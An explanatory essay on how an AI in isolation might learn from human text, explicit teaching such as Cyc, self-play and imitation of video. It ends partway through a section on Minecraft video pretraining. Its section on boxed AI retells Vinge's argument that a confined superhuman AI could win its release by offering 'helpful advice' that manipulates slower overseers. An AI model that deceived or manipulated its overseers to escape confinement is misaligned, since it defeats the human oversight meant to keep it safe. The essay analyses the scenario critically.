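# What an AI Trained in Isolation Can Learn: From People's Behaviour and Speech, From Explicit Teaching, and From Itself

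## What does it mean for an AI to learn in isolation?

In machine learning, a program gets better at a task through data or practice, without a programmer writing out every step. Most of the data comes from people. Developers collect books, web pages, video and logs of what people did, and the program adjusts to the patterns in them. Any record of what people have said, written or done counts as human data once a developer trains a system on it.

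A boxed system is an AI whose builders deliberately restrict its exchange of information with the outside world during training, during use, or both. A hospital may run one on a network with no internet connection because patient records must stay in the building. A safety researcher may box a powerful system to study it before it can act on the outside world.

Could an AI in a sealed computer learn as a child does, by listening to people, watching them, and trying things to see what happens, or would someone have to teach it everything explicitly? The word "sealed" is vague, because a builder can seal a machine before it has learned anything or after it has read many books.

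### Three ways to learn chess, and three kinds of seal

A newcomer to chess who has only a rule book can learn how each piece moves and what checkmate is. The rule book is a form of explicit teaching, which is knowledge given as stated facts, rules, instructions or labelled answers. It includes all the rules, but the newcomer still plays badly because it contains almost nothing about which legal moves are good.

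Another newcomer watches games at a chess club for a month. Nobody explains anything, but the newcomer sees that knights always move in an L shape and that strong players move their kings toward a corner early. Watching teaches good habits along with the rules, but it can miss rules that rarely apply. En passant, for example, is a capture allowed only on the move right after a pawn advances two squares, and it might not occur in a month of watching.

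The newcomer could also learn just by playing, with a board, an opponent and a device that rejects illegal moves and announces checkmate. Trial and error can lead to strong moves that no person has ever played, but it can't reveal that people call a certain opening the Sicilian Defence, because the name has no effect on the game.

In practice these sources overlap. A rule book is both a statement of facts and a sample of how people write. A system trained on a million web pages takes in a lot of explicit teaching that the writers meant for other readers.

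Isolation varies just as much. The strictest kind uses no human data in training. A looser kind uses human data but fixes or filters it, so that it stops at a chosen date or omits a chosen subject. In the third kind, the system may have trained on anything but now runs without a live connection to the world. The table shows how each kind of isolation combines with each source of knowledge, using chess as the example.

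| | Explicit teaching | Observation of people | The system's own trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human data in training | Programmers build the rules of chess into the board software | None: the system has no human games to study | The system plays against itself, starting from random moves |
| Human data fixed or filtered | A rule book from 1900, or a newer one without its chapter on endgames | An archive of games that stops at a chosen year | Practice games, after the system has studied the archive |
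| Finished system with no live connection | A user types in the rules of a new chess variant | A user pastes in an opponent's last ten games | The system tests moves on a board program inside the same machine |

Only one cell in the table is empty, by definition. The cell to its left is harder to empty, because even a builder who withholds every human game must supply the rules, a definition of winning and the design of the learning program, all of which come from people.

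The bottom row causes the most confusion in ordinary talk about "isolated" AI. A system that trained on much of the public web and then lost its connection still has a large stock of knowledge about people, and whoever types to it adds more.

### How a model takes in knowledge

An AI learns through a model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The model takes in text or an image as numbers and produces a prediction or an action, which depends on the weights. Training means changing the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the dominant method, deep learning, as using large computational resources to help models learn complex relationships and abstract features from very large datasets. According to the same report, developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

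A language model's first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text. Suppose the text is a record of a chess game that so far runs "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". The model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the training program compares these probabilities with the move the player made. If the model gave that move a probability p, a standard measure of the error is −log₂ p, which is three bits when p is one in eight and one bit when p is one in two. The program shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Nobody tells the model what a knight is, but weights that reflect how knights move predict game records better than weights that do not.

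Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as chess games with a master's comments. It also changes the model's weights, whereas in-context learning leaves them unchanged. If a user types in the rules of a chess variant where pawns move sideways, the model can often follow them for as long as that text remains in its context. In a new session without the text, it no longer has those rules. A model with frozen weights can therefore still learn in isolation, but only from its input, and only temporarily unless someone stores the text and supplies it again.

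Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that earned reward more likely. In a sealed machine, the trials usually take place in a simulation, a program that computes what follows from each action. A simulation of chess is exact because the rules fully define the game, but a simulated kitchen is an approximation, and the system can learn only as much about kitchens as the designer put in.

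An AI learning in isolation also needs a source of reward. One source is a verifier, which is anything that checks whether an answer is right, such as the rules of a game, a program that runs code, or a proof checker, which tests whether each line of a mathematical argument follows from earlier ones. These verifiers can be used without human input during training. No comparable program exists for judging whether a joke is funny or an apology sounds sincere, so that judgement has to come from people or from a model that learned from people.

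The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have increasingly come from post-training, the work done on a model after pretraining, and from extra computation when the model is used. Earlier improvements came largely from pretraining bigger models with more data and computing power. Post-training often relies on examples and ratings from people, and it starts from a pretrained model, so this shift does not show that human data matters less than it did.

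### Turing's child machine

The choice between programming a machine by hand and letting it learn is older than any of these methods. The mathematician Alan Turing described it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The paper introduced the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. Turing first estimated the work needed to program such a machine by hand. He said he would be surprised if it needed more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage, and he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". (They would produce about 1.1 billion digits, which is consistent with his storage figure.) He thought a faster method was desirable.

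Turing's alternative was to write a program for a child's mind and then educate it. He thought an adult mind comes from its initial state, its education, and its experience outside education. He hoped that the initial state was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and so would be easy to program. He expected the education to take about as much work as a human child's. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, then alter the design and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection.

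The machine would have no legs and perhaps no eyes, but Turing thought it could still be educated. He cited Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, to show that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. Keller's channel to other people was very narrow, but she could ask questions through it and get answers. A fixed archive allows communication in only one direction, so a system can train on a sentence a thousand times but never ask what the writer meant. Turing did not discuss whether one-way communication is enough.

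Turing also argued that if a teacher can communicate only by rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. He imagined a child learning to recite a poem who could discover the text only by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess.

The same arithmetic works for chess. A game's result is a win, a draw or a loss, so it carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A full record of the game might have eighty moves, each chosen from some thirty legal ones, so it can carry up to 80 × log₂ 30, a little under 400 bits. The true figure is lower because good moves are partly predictable, but watching a game still provides far more information than being told its result.

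That is a strong case against learning alone in some subjects, but not in all of them, because Turing's limit applies only to what a teacher sends. The rules of chess already settle which moves are best, so a machine that has the rules can keep working out their consequences by itself. This is how DeepMind's AlphaZero could learn the game by playing itself. A machine can't calculate the meaning of a word, however, because people could just as well have used another word.

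Turing's remedy was a second, "unemotional" channel, through which the teacher could give orders in a symbolic language. In his sketch, the machine has logical inference built in. When the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine stores the fact that the teacher said so. It already holds the statement that everything the teacher says is true. It derives the order from these two statements as an established imperative, and it is built so that established imperatives trigger the matching action. This is a very pure form of explicit teaching, and Cyc, a later project to write common sense into a computer by hand, took statement-by-statement teaching much further. Turing's scheme works only if the machine can already interpret what the teacher says.

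Turing wrote that some of the machine's rules might come from authority, while the machine might produce others itself. He described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher "or some other criterion", which could be what people now call a verifier. His example of a search was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A machine can do this without a teacher by trying numbers at random and checking each by arithmetic until it reaches 81.

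Turing's analogy between minds and nuclear piles is one way to think about how far a machine might get on a fixed stock of ideas. When a neutron enters a pile of fissile material below critical size, the disturbance it causes dies away; above that size, the disturbance keeps growing. Turing suggested that most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea put into them produces on average less than one idea in reply. He gave no formula, but if each idea leads to k further ideas and k is below one, a single idea from outside yields 1/(1 − k) ideas in total, counting itself. That is two ideas at k = 0.5 and ten at k = 0.9. At k = 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Turing did not claim that this was a convincing argument, and one obvious weakness is that k must depend on the subject, since a page of chess rules has more consequences than anyone will exhaust and a page of telephone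 numbers has hardly any.

In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, Turing had sounded more doubtful about solitary machines than he did in his 1950 paper. The paper grew out of that lecture and a 1948 report, both unpublished in his lifetime, according to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*. In the lecture, quoted in Tech Monitor's *20th of February, 1947*, he warned against expecting a machine to build up much on its own, since no man adds very much to the body of knowledge. He said a machine must have "contact with human beings" to adapt itself to their standards.

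These are separate claims, and the one about standards is more convincing. How much a machine can discover alone depends on the machine and the subject, and the limit on what one person can add in a lifetime need not apply to it. But people decide what counts as good work or as polite, so a machine with no information about people can't adapt to their standards. Turing saw a case for starting with an abstract activity such as chess, and a case for giving the machine good sense organs and teaching it English by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and wanted both to be tried.

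### The box

Turing wanted more contact between machines and people. The idea of deliberately keeping a powerful AI away from people came instead from worries about control. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) attributes one version to the engineer Eric Drexler, who held that people could restrict superhuman machines with rules or physical confinement and then safely examine and use their results.

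Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, thought confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that within a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. At that ratio, five years for the prisoner are about two and a half minutes for the masters. He also objected to built-in rules, arguing that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine plainly less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition would then favour the dangerous, unrestricted kind.

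The prisoner in the story of the house relies largely on speed, but Vinge doubted that speed was enough. He suggested that even if a dog's mind ran very fast, a thousand years of a dog's life might not add up to any human insight. The prisoner also knows the masters' language before he is locked in and has some idea of what they would consider helpful advice, an advantage Vinge did not discuss. An AI trained on human data could bring similar knowledge into its isolation, but one trained only on chess would start with just a board and a set of rules, and would have no reason to suppose that anyone was outside.

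## Must an AI be taught everything explicitly?

Turing guessed that sixty people could program his machine by hand in fifty years, or 3,000 person-years of work. Cyc, which the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984, has taken about 2,000. Lenat wanted to give a computer common sense by having people write it down, one statement at a time, in a logical language the computer could reason with. If a boxed system could learn only from explicit teaching, its builders would have to do something like this.

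### Writing down what everyone knows

Cyc's staff were more interested in what encyclopedias leave out than in the facts they contain. Lenat (1995) gave the examples that a person has to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. He thought such statements were unlikely to appear in any book, even a children's book, because saying them to someone would be confusing or insulting.

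The staff found them by reading ordinary text and looking for places where the writer had relied on the reader's knowledge. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about a horse led into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" is changed to "roof", they know that it refers to the barn. From this pair, a member of staff would write down that horses have heads, and that barns have roofs but no heads.

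Next, the staff made each statement as general as possible while keeping it usually true. "Different horses don't share a leg" became "different physical objects don't share physical parts". A software tool flagged existing entries that seemed to contradict the new one, and the staff worked out the context in which each was true. For example, standing up and cheering shows approval at a football game, but not in a lecture.

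By 2023, people had entered tens of millions of assertions into Cyc by hand. Liu's *Cyc*, a critical history of the project, puts the total at 30 million rules, 200 million dollars and about 2,000 person-years. With a working year of 2,000 hours, that is about eight minutes and just under seven dollars per rule. Cycorp, the company Lenat founded to continue the project, found that larger teams generally got less done in total because their work became less coherent.

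Good generalisations saved Cyc's staff from having to write a great many rules. Lenat and Marcus point out that Cyc would need about a hundred million separate rules to know that a moose is not a mouse, a mouse is not an oak, and so on for every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. The staff instead gave Cyc the standard biological classification and one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one falls inside the other. Biologists had already worked out that classification, but few parts of everyday life have one as tidy.

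### From rules to answers

Lenat and Marcus also show how Cyc gets from rules to an answer. Suppose a person sees their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling? Cyc needs six pieces of common sense:

- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- People love their children.
- Someone who sees an event knows what happened and who did it.
- Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
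- People become happy when they find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
- People smile when something makes them happy.

In logical notation, the second rule is ∀x ∀y ((Person(x) ∧ parent(x, y)) → loves(x, y)). Here ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and → means "implies". To show that the person is smiling, the program first assumes that the person is not smiling. It then combines statements two at a time. For example, the first two rules imply that people love their daughters, so this person loves this daughter. After about half a dozen more steps, the program reaches a contradiction, so the assumption was false and the person is smiling. The list of steps also explains the answer.

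The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises are only usually true. If each of the six held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). With a hundred premises that each held 99% of the time, also independently, the figure would be about 37%. The conclusion might still be true for some other reason, but the argument for it would be weak. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains can lead to errors, and they suggest that a logical reasoner and a language model could each be used to check the other's output.

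Speed was a harder problem, because a logical language that can express anything people say is very slow to reason in. Cyc's developers therefore stored the same knowledge in several simpler forms and wrote a fast, specialised program for each. One of these programs works out chains of location in advance, so Cyc can check whether Austin is in the Milky Way with a single lookup. Cyc had 20 such programs in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. When Cyc was too slow at a task, the developers often asked human experts how they did it quickly, then wrote the shortcut into another program, so they were teaching Cyc ways of thinking as well as facts. The original all-purpose reasoner timed out on more than a million queries in a row, according to Lenat, and his team eventually switched it off.

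### Why people disagree about Cyc

Cyc can answer a huge number of questions whose answers nobody typed in, such as how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had. It also found paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc spotted a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other years earlier, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. The Cleveland Clinic, another customer, used it to turn doctors' questions about heart patients into database searches. Lenat, Cyc's founder, said in 2019 that about 95% of the assertions Cyc used for the clinic's questions were already in the system. If his figure is right, the common sense was reusable.

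Lenat had promised that typing in knowledge would be only the first phase, after which Cyc would know enough to learn by reading and later by doing its own experiments. Around 1990 he expected the reading to start by 1995. In 2001 he expected Cyc to know as much as a typical person by 2007. In 2016 he described Cyc as more or less done, but it still did not learn by itself as he had planned. Liu concludes that there is no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc and that the company's secrecy made matters worse.

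The secrecy also makes Cyc hard to judge. In 2015, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who later wrote the 2023 paper with Lenat, complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could and could not do. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes the response to Cyc outside the company as lukewarm and suggests that Cyc's closed nature may be one reason. Wolfram called Cyc a "magnificent experiment" in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), but had never managed to use it himself.

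Cyc's defenders care more about the problem it addresses than about the system itself. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus does not expect Cyc to replace language models, but he argues that machines still need some way to represent common sense and reason about it. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus argue for combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning like Cyc's.

The critics are right about Lenat's plan, since forty years of explicit teaching did not produce a system that could take over its own education. The defenders still have a reasonable argument about reliability, because people can inspect and correct a written rule more easily than billions of weights. But that argument is about how an AI should store and check common sense, so it does not show that people have to type it in.

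Explicit teaching can also leave gaps that the teachers don't notice. Early on, Cyc concluded that a bronze statue was still a statue after someone melted it into slag. It had a rule that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid, but nobody had thought to add that a statue has to keep its shape. The staff could fix this only because they noticed the wrong answer. In a boxed system that nobody questioned, the gap could have remained indefinitely.

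### Learning common sense from text

A system that learns only from text can acquire some common sense even if people rarely write it down, because some sentences make sense only to a reader who already has it. Lenat's staff found many of their rules by reading text and identifying what a reader had to know to understand it, such as that barns don't have heads. A language model processes the same sentences during pretraining. If its weights don't reflect the missing fact, it predicts some of the words badly, and training changes the weights to reduce the error.

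As with the chess moves, the error for one prediction is −log₂ p. For a text made up of the words w₁, w₂, and so on up to w_T, the total error L is the sum over all the words:

L = −Σₜ₌₁ᵀ log₂ p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", so each term depends on how well the model predicted a word from everything before it. (Real models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words, but the principle is the same.) Pretraining reduces L.

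Take the sentence "My nan's horse shook its head". The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Word | Probability given the words before it | Error in bits |
|---|---|---|
| My | 1/16 | 4 |
| nan's | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| horse | 1/256 | 8 |
| shook | 1/64 | 6 |
| its | 1/2 | 1 |
| head | 1/2 | 1 |

The total is 30 bits, so the model gave the whole sentence a probability of 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. The probability is this low partly because there are a great many possible sentences, so we judge the weights by whether another set would give the sentence a higher probability.

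Grammar helps a model predict "its". A model that had not learned which pronouns go with animals might give the word a probability of only 1/32, and the error would be five bits instead of one. Facts about horses help a model predict "head". If it treated "roof", "engine" and "head" as equally likely things for a horse to shake, it might give "head" a probability of 1/1,024, and the error would be nine bits higher.

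Knowing something about the speaker helps a model predict "nan's", because "nan" is a common British word for a grandmother. If the text before this sentence contained "Mum" and "colour", a good model would raise the probability of "nan's", perhaps to 1/64, and need four fewer bits to encode it. The same reasoning applies to a writer's age, mood, job, honesty and mistakes. To predict the next line of an essay by someone who believes the Earth is flat, a model has to predict what that person thinks rather than what is true. A vintage model, trained only on text from before a chosen date, will therefore learn the common errors of its period along with the common sense.

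*Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, gives a medical example. A hospital report describes a patient with confusion and tremors, and the next word is the result of a blood test for ammonia. A model gives "elevated" a probability of 70% and "normal" 20%, but the actual word is "normal". The model's error is about 2.3 bits, compared with about half a bit if the result had been "elevated". The model had a harder task than the doctor who wrote the report, because it had to work out the probable result while the doctor only had to copy it down. Knowledge of medicine would help the model do this.

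Lenat and Marcus object that this kind of training makes a model's output plausible without making it correct. When they tried ChatGPT in 2023, it answered that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. In *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, Stefik and Price (2023) make the related complaint that models trained on web text can't tell where information came from or whether to trust it. They compare these models to pedantic children with book knowledge and no experience.

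Language models' common-sense mistakes are a good reason not to believe everything they write, and *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata* holds that the problem remained in 2025. But these mistakes are weak evidence that text can't teach common sense. A mistake by a 2023 model shows that it had learned something imperfectly, and later models answer such questions much better without anyone having entered the answers as rules.

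### The explicit lessons that remain

After pretraining, a model can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. If a user asks it for the capital of Peru, it may respond with another geography question, because questions often come in lists. Developers fix this with fine-tuning, which is explicit teaching.

The simplest method is to train the model on instructions paired with good answers. Developers also ask people which of two answers is better. They use these choices to train a second model that predicts what people would prefer, then use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Some developers also write down principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model uses a short list of principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and the developers then train it on the improved versions.

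None of this takes much data compared with pretraining. To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT described in 2022, OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts with example answers and about 33,000 more for ratings. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A little explicit teaching changed the model's behaviour a great deal, but it drew on what the model had already learned from text.

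DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, is a larger example. DeepSeek reported pretraining it on 14.8 trillion tokens and then using 1.5 million instruction examples, many of them written by models. If each example was 1,000 tokens long, which is a guess, the examples would come to about 0.01% of the pretraining text. DeepSeek also reported that all the work after pretraining took about 5,000 of the 2.79 million hours of processor time, or roughly 0.2%.

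Post-training has grown since then, and much of the growth has been in reinforcement learning with a verifier, such as a program that runs the code the model writes. In this kind of training, nobody tells the model how to solve the problem.

The tiny share understates how much explicit teaching a model gets, because pretraining data also includes textbooks, dictionaries and instruction manuals. It is hard to tell how much a model learned from the explanations in those books and how much from the ordinary sentences around them. To separate the two, researchers needed a subject that a model had almost certainly never seen.

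### Learning a language from a grammar book

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun, Visser and colleagues, 2023) tests whether language models can translate new sentences between Kalamang and English when their input includes material from a grammar of several hundred pages, a bilingual word list and a few hundred translated sentences. This is in-context learning, so it resembles giving a book to an isolated AI that has already been trained.

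The researchers scored the translations from 0 to 100 with chrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a correct one. One person also learned Kalamang from the same materials and took the test.

| | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model in 2023 | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| Person who studied the same materials | 51.6 | 57.0 |

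In 2024, Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 Pro model, which could take in a whole grammar book at once, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same book. The model seemed to have learned the language from the book's explanations.

A grammar book is full of examples, though. Several Kalamang sentences with English translations usually follow a paragraph about word order. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Aycock and colleagues separated the book's translated examples from its explanations and gave models one part, the other, or both. Almost all of the improvement came from the examples, and the pattern was similar for Nepali and Guarani. A conventional translation model that they fine-tuned on translated sentences did about as well as a large language model with the grammar book.

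The explanations were useful for other tasks. Aycock and colleagues asked models to judge whether sentences were grammatical and to label the function of each part of a word. A compact description of the language's grammatical features helped with both, as one would expect for questions about grammar. The difficulty in translation is mostly choosing the right words and putting them together. A translated sentence shows how to do both, while a rule about word order doesn't supply the words.

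The result is for language models from 2024 and may partly reflect how badly they applied rules spread across a long book. A model better at applying such rules could learn more from the explanations. The result also doesn't apply to every subject. The rules of a new chess variant are short and complete, so a model that can follow them may need no examples to make legal moves. But translated sentences are a good way to start teaching an isolated AI a new language.

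### How much language does a learner need?

A language model learns from other people's sentences somewhat as a child does, but it is trained on far more of them. Children hear between two and seven million words a year, so most have heard fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times that number. If a model really needed so much text, an isolated AI with only a modest library would struggle to learn a language.

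Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake used much less data in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024). A child wore a head-mounted camera for some hours each week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of recordings they used covered perhaps 1% of the child's waking life in that period and provided about 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

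One neural network learned to turn a video frame into a list of numbers, and another learned to do the same for an utterance. Training made the two lists more alike if the frame and the utterance came from the same moment, and less alike otherwise. Nobody labelled the objects. If adults often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the numbers for the word and the picture gradually become similar.

In the test, the model had to match a word such as "ball" to one of four pictures from the child's recordings. It was right 61.6% of the time across 22 categories, where guessing would give 25%. A model trained on randomly shuffled utterances and frames scored at about chance. The original model was still right about 35% of the time when tested on photographs of objects on plain backgrounds, which looked quite unlike the child's home.

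This shows that some word meanings can be learned from ordinary experience with a fairly general learning method. The model's task was easier than the child's in one respect, because the researchers supplied written transcripts and the model did not have to pick out words from a stream of sound. The test also used single words for visible things, which leaves out words like "because" and "yesterday". Learning what to do by watching someone act is harder still and depends on other methods.

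The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, deals with whole sentences. Research teams compete to train the best language model on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The organisers provide a collection that includes speech to children, other conversations, film subtitles and children's books. They reported that the first year's winning models did better on the challenge's tests than models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried giving their models simple text first and harder text later, as a school would, but this rarely helped much, and changes to the model's design helped more.

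The winner in 2024, GPT-BERT, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words in the middle of a text. One test used pairs of sentences such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", and the model was right if it gave the grammatical one a higher probability. GPT-BERT got about 86% right after training on 100 million words and about 81% after 10 million. On a test of basic knowledge about objects, people and places, it got less than 60% after either amount of training. Guessing would give 50% on both tests.

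A model can learn a lot of grammar from roughly as much language as a child hears, but it seems to need far more text to learn about the world. This is not surprising, because every sentence contains grammar, while a particular fact about barns may come up only once in a million words. A child can also learn about barns in other ways, such as by visiting one. In 2024, teams that trained models on pictures as well as text did not beat the organisers' own baseline models, so simply adding images was not enough.

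The comparison with children also favours the models because a team could run the same 100 million words through its model many times, while a child hears most sentences once. The organisers found that models trained with more computation generally did better. For the 2025 challenge, they limited the number of passes through the data and added a category in which a small model could learn by interacting with a larger one. This category is closer to Turing's idea of education, in which the pupil can respond to the teacher.

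### Are children born with grammar?

Many linguists have argued that children cannot learn a language just from what they hear. The American linguist Noam Chomsky holds that people are born with a universal grammar, a set of principles that all human languages share. His main argument, which he calls the poverty of the stimulus, is that the sentences children hear are too few and too ambiguous to determine the grammar they end up with.

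People often support this view with a mathematical result that E. Mark Gold published in 1967. Suppose a learner hears only correct sentences and nobody points out its mistakes. If the learner settles on a grammar that allows too much, no later sentence will prove it wrong, because its grammar already permits every sentence it hears. Gold showed that under these conditions no method is guaranteed to find the right grammar for every language in some quite simple families of languages. The learner needs to rule out many possibilities in advance, and universal grammar would do that.

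The usual reply is that learners can use probability. Suppose a child's tentative grammar allows a construction that should appear in about one sentence in a thousand. If that grammar is right, the probability of hearing 10,000 sentences without the construction is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. A child who hears that many without it has good reason to drop the construction, even though nobody has said it is wrong. A language model does something like this whenever it lowers the probability of phrases that don't appear.

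In *Three Things That LLMs Have Made Us Rethink*, written a year after ChatGPT's release, the Australian roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls that followers of Chomsky at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used to say that nothing useful would come out of statistical approaches to language. He thinks ChatGPT proved them wrong. But he also notes that ChatGPT had seen vastly more language than any child, so universal grammar might still be necessary for a learner with limited data.

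The BabyLM results make that fallback position harder to defend, since models with no built-in rules of grammar learned a lot from 10 million words. They don't refute it completely, because models trained on that much text still made mistakes on nearly one pair in five, and choosing between two options is easier than speaking. Children can also go beyond what they hear. When adults without a common language communicate in a pidgin, a simplified mixture of several languages, their children can turn it into a full language with a more regular grammar, though linguists disagree about how much of this the children do alone.

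The models also don't start entirely blank. Engineers chose their structure after years of seeing which designs worked well on human language, much as Turing expected his experimenter to keep redesigning the child machine. That structure is a kind of innate knowledge, although it is nothing like a list of grammatical principles. Children's innate knowledge may be equally general, or it may include ideas about objects and people that help them work out what a sentence is about.

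Stefik and Price want to build AIs that start with a set of innate abilities and then learn as children do, by handling objects and interacting with people. In 2023, they wrote that no such project had fully reached the level of a two-year-old who does not yet speak fluently. Language models learned to write essays long before any robot could pick up language as a toddler does, so training on very large amounts of text is still the most successful way for an AI to learn language without lessons.

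## Can an AI learn skills by watching people?

A language model already learns by copying what people do, because writing is an action and text is a complete record of it. A video of someone frying an egg records much less of the action. It shows the pan and the hand, but not how hard the fingers gripped or what commands a robot would have to send its motors to do the same.

Imitation learning trains a system to act as a demonstrator did in the same situation. It is easiest when someone has recorded both what the demonstrator saw and what they did. With video alone, the system also has to work out what the actions were.

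### Copying recorded actions

Suppose an engineer wants a program to steer a car in a racing game. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, works like this:

- A person plays the game while the computer saves each screen image and the position of the joystick at that moment.
- The engineer trains a model to predict the joystick position from the image. Training reduces the model's error just as it does when a language model predicts the next word.
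- The model plays the game. It receives an image and chooses a joystick position, and the next image depends on its choice.

During training, every image comes from the person's driving, but once the model plays, the images come from its own. If it drifts off the track, the images show grass. The person rarely drove on the grass, so the model has had few examples of how to get back. This makes it more likely to make another mistake, which would take it even further from anything in its training.

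Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose that a task has T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the model makes a mistake with probability e in the situations the demonstrator meets. If J is the expected total cost, then

J(model) ≤ J(demonstrator) + eT²

If a model is right 99% of the time on a task of 100 steps, eT² is 0.01 × 100², or 100. That is also the highest possible total loss on a task of 100 steps, so the formula doesn't guarantee that the model will do better than the worst case.

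A simple example shows where the square comes from. Suppose the demonstrator never makes a mistake, and the model, which was 99% accurate in training, gets every step wrong after its first mistake. The probability that it has gone wrong by step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Adding this up gives about 37 mistakes on average over 100 steps, and about 114 over 200. In a longer task, the model has more chances to make a first mistake and more steps to get wrong after an early one.

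*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. After some ordinary training, the model drives while the demonstrator watches and records what he or she would have done at each image. The engineer adds these answers to the data, retrains the model on everything so far, and repeats. The data then include images taken on the grass, paired with the correct way to get off it.

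The model then makes at most about ueT extra mistakes, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If u is 1, the earlier example gives 1 × 0.01 × 100, or one extra mistake. Here e is the error rate in the situations the model itself reaches, so the model has to become accurate there too. The benefit also depends on being able to recover. If one mistake sends the car over a cliff, u may be nearly as large as T, and asking the demonstrator doesn't improve the guarantee.

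A boxed system with only an archive can't use DAgger, because nobody is there to say what a good driver would do once the car is on the grass. Turing's teacher and pupil didn't have this problem because they could communicate in both directions. The archive may still contain some of the answers. Recordings of clumsy drivers who leave the track and return could be more useful than recordings of champions.

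The formula also describes the worst case, and in many real tasks small mistakes do little harm. But if a learner can only watch, accuracy on the recordings is no general guarantee of competence at the task. The learner needs recordings that cover the task very well, or some way to practise. It can also go wrong for other reasons, such as copying a habit that merely accompanies the right action.

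### Guessing the keys from Minecraft videos

Minecraft has become the standard test of learning from video. Players start with nothing in a randomly generated world. To get a diamond, they have to chop wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better one, smelt iron in a furnace, make an iron pickaxe and dig deep underground. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes, which is 24,000 actions at 20 actions per second. For a task that long, e would have to be below one in 576 million to keep eT² under 1.

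People have put an enormous amount of Minecraft video online, but it shows only the screen, not the keys the players pressed. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI inferred the missing keypresses. The researchers paid contractors to play while software recorded their keys and mouse. They then trained a model on 1,962 hours of these recordings to guess the player's action at each moment of a video. The model got 90.6% of keypresses right on recordings it was not trained on.

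Next, the researchers found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video online. They removed footage that had logos or faces over the picture or came from other game modes, which left about 70,000 hours. The labeller predicted the actions in all of it, and the researchers used behavioural cloning to train a second model, the player, on the labelled video. True labels covered less than 3% of the total hours.

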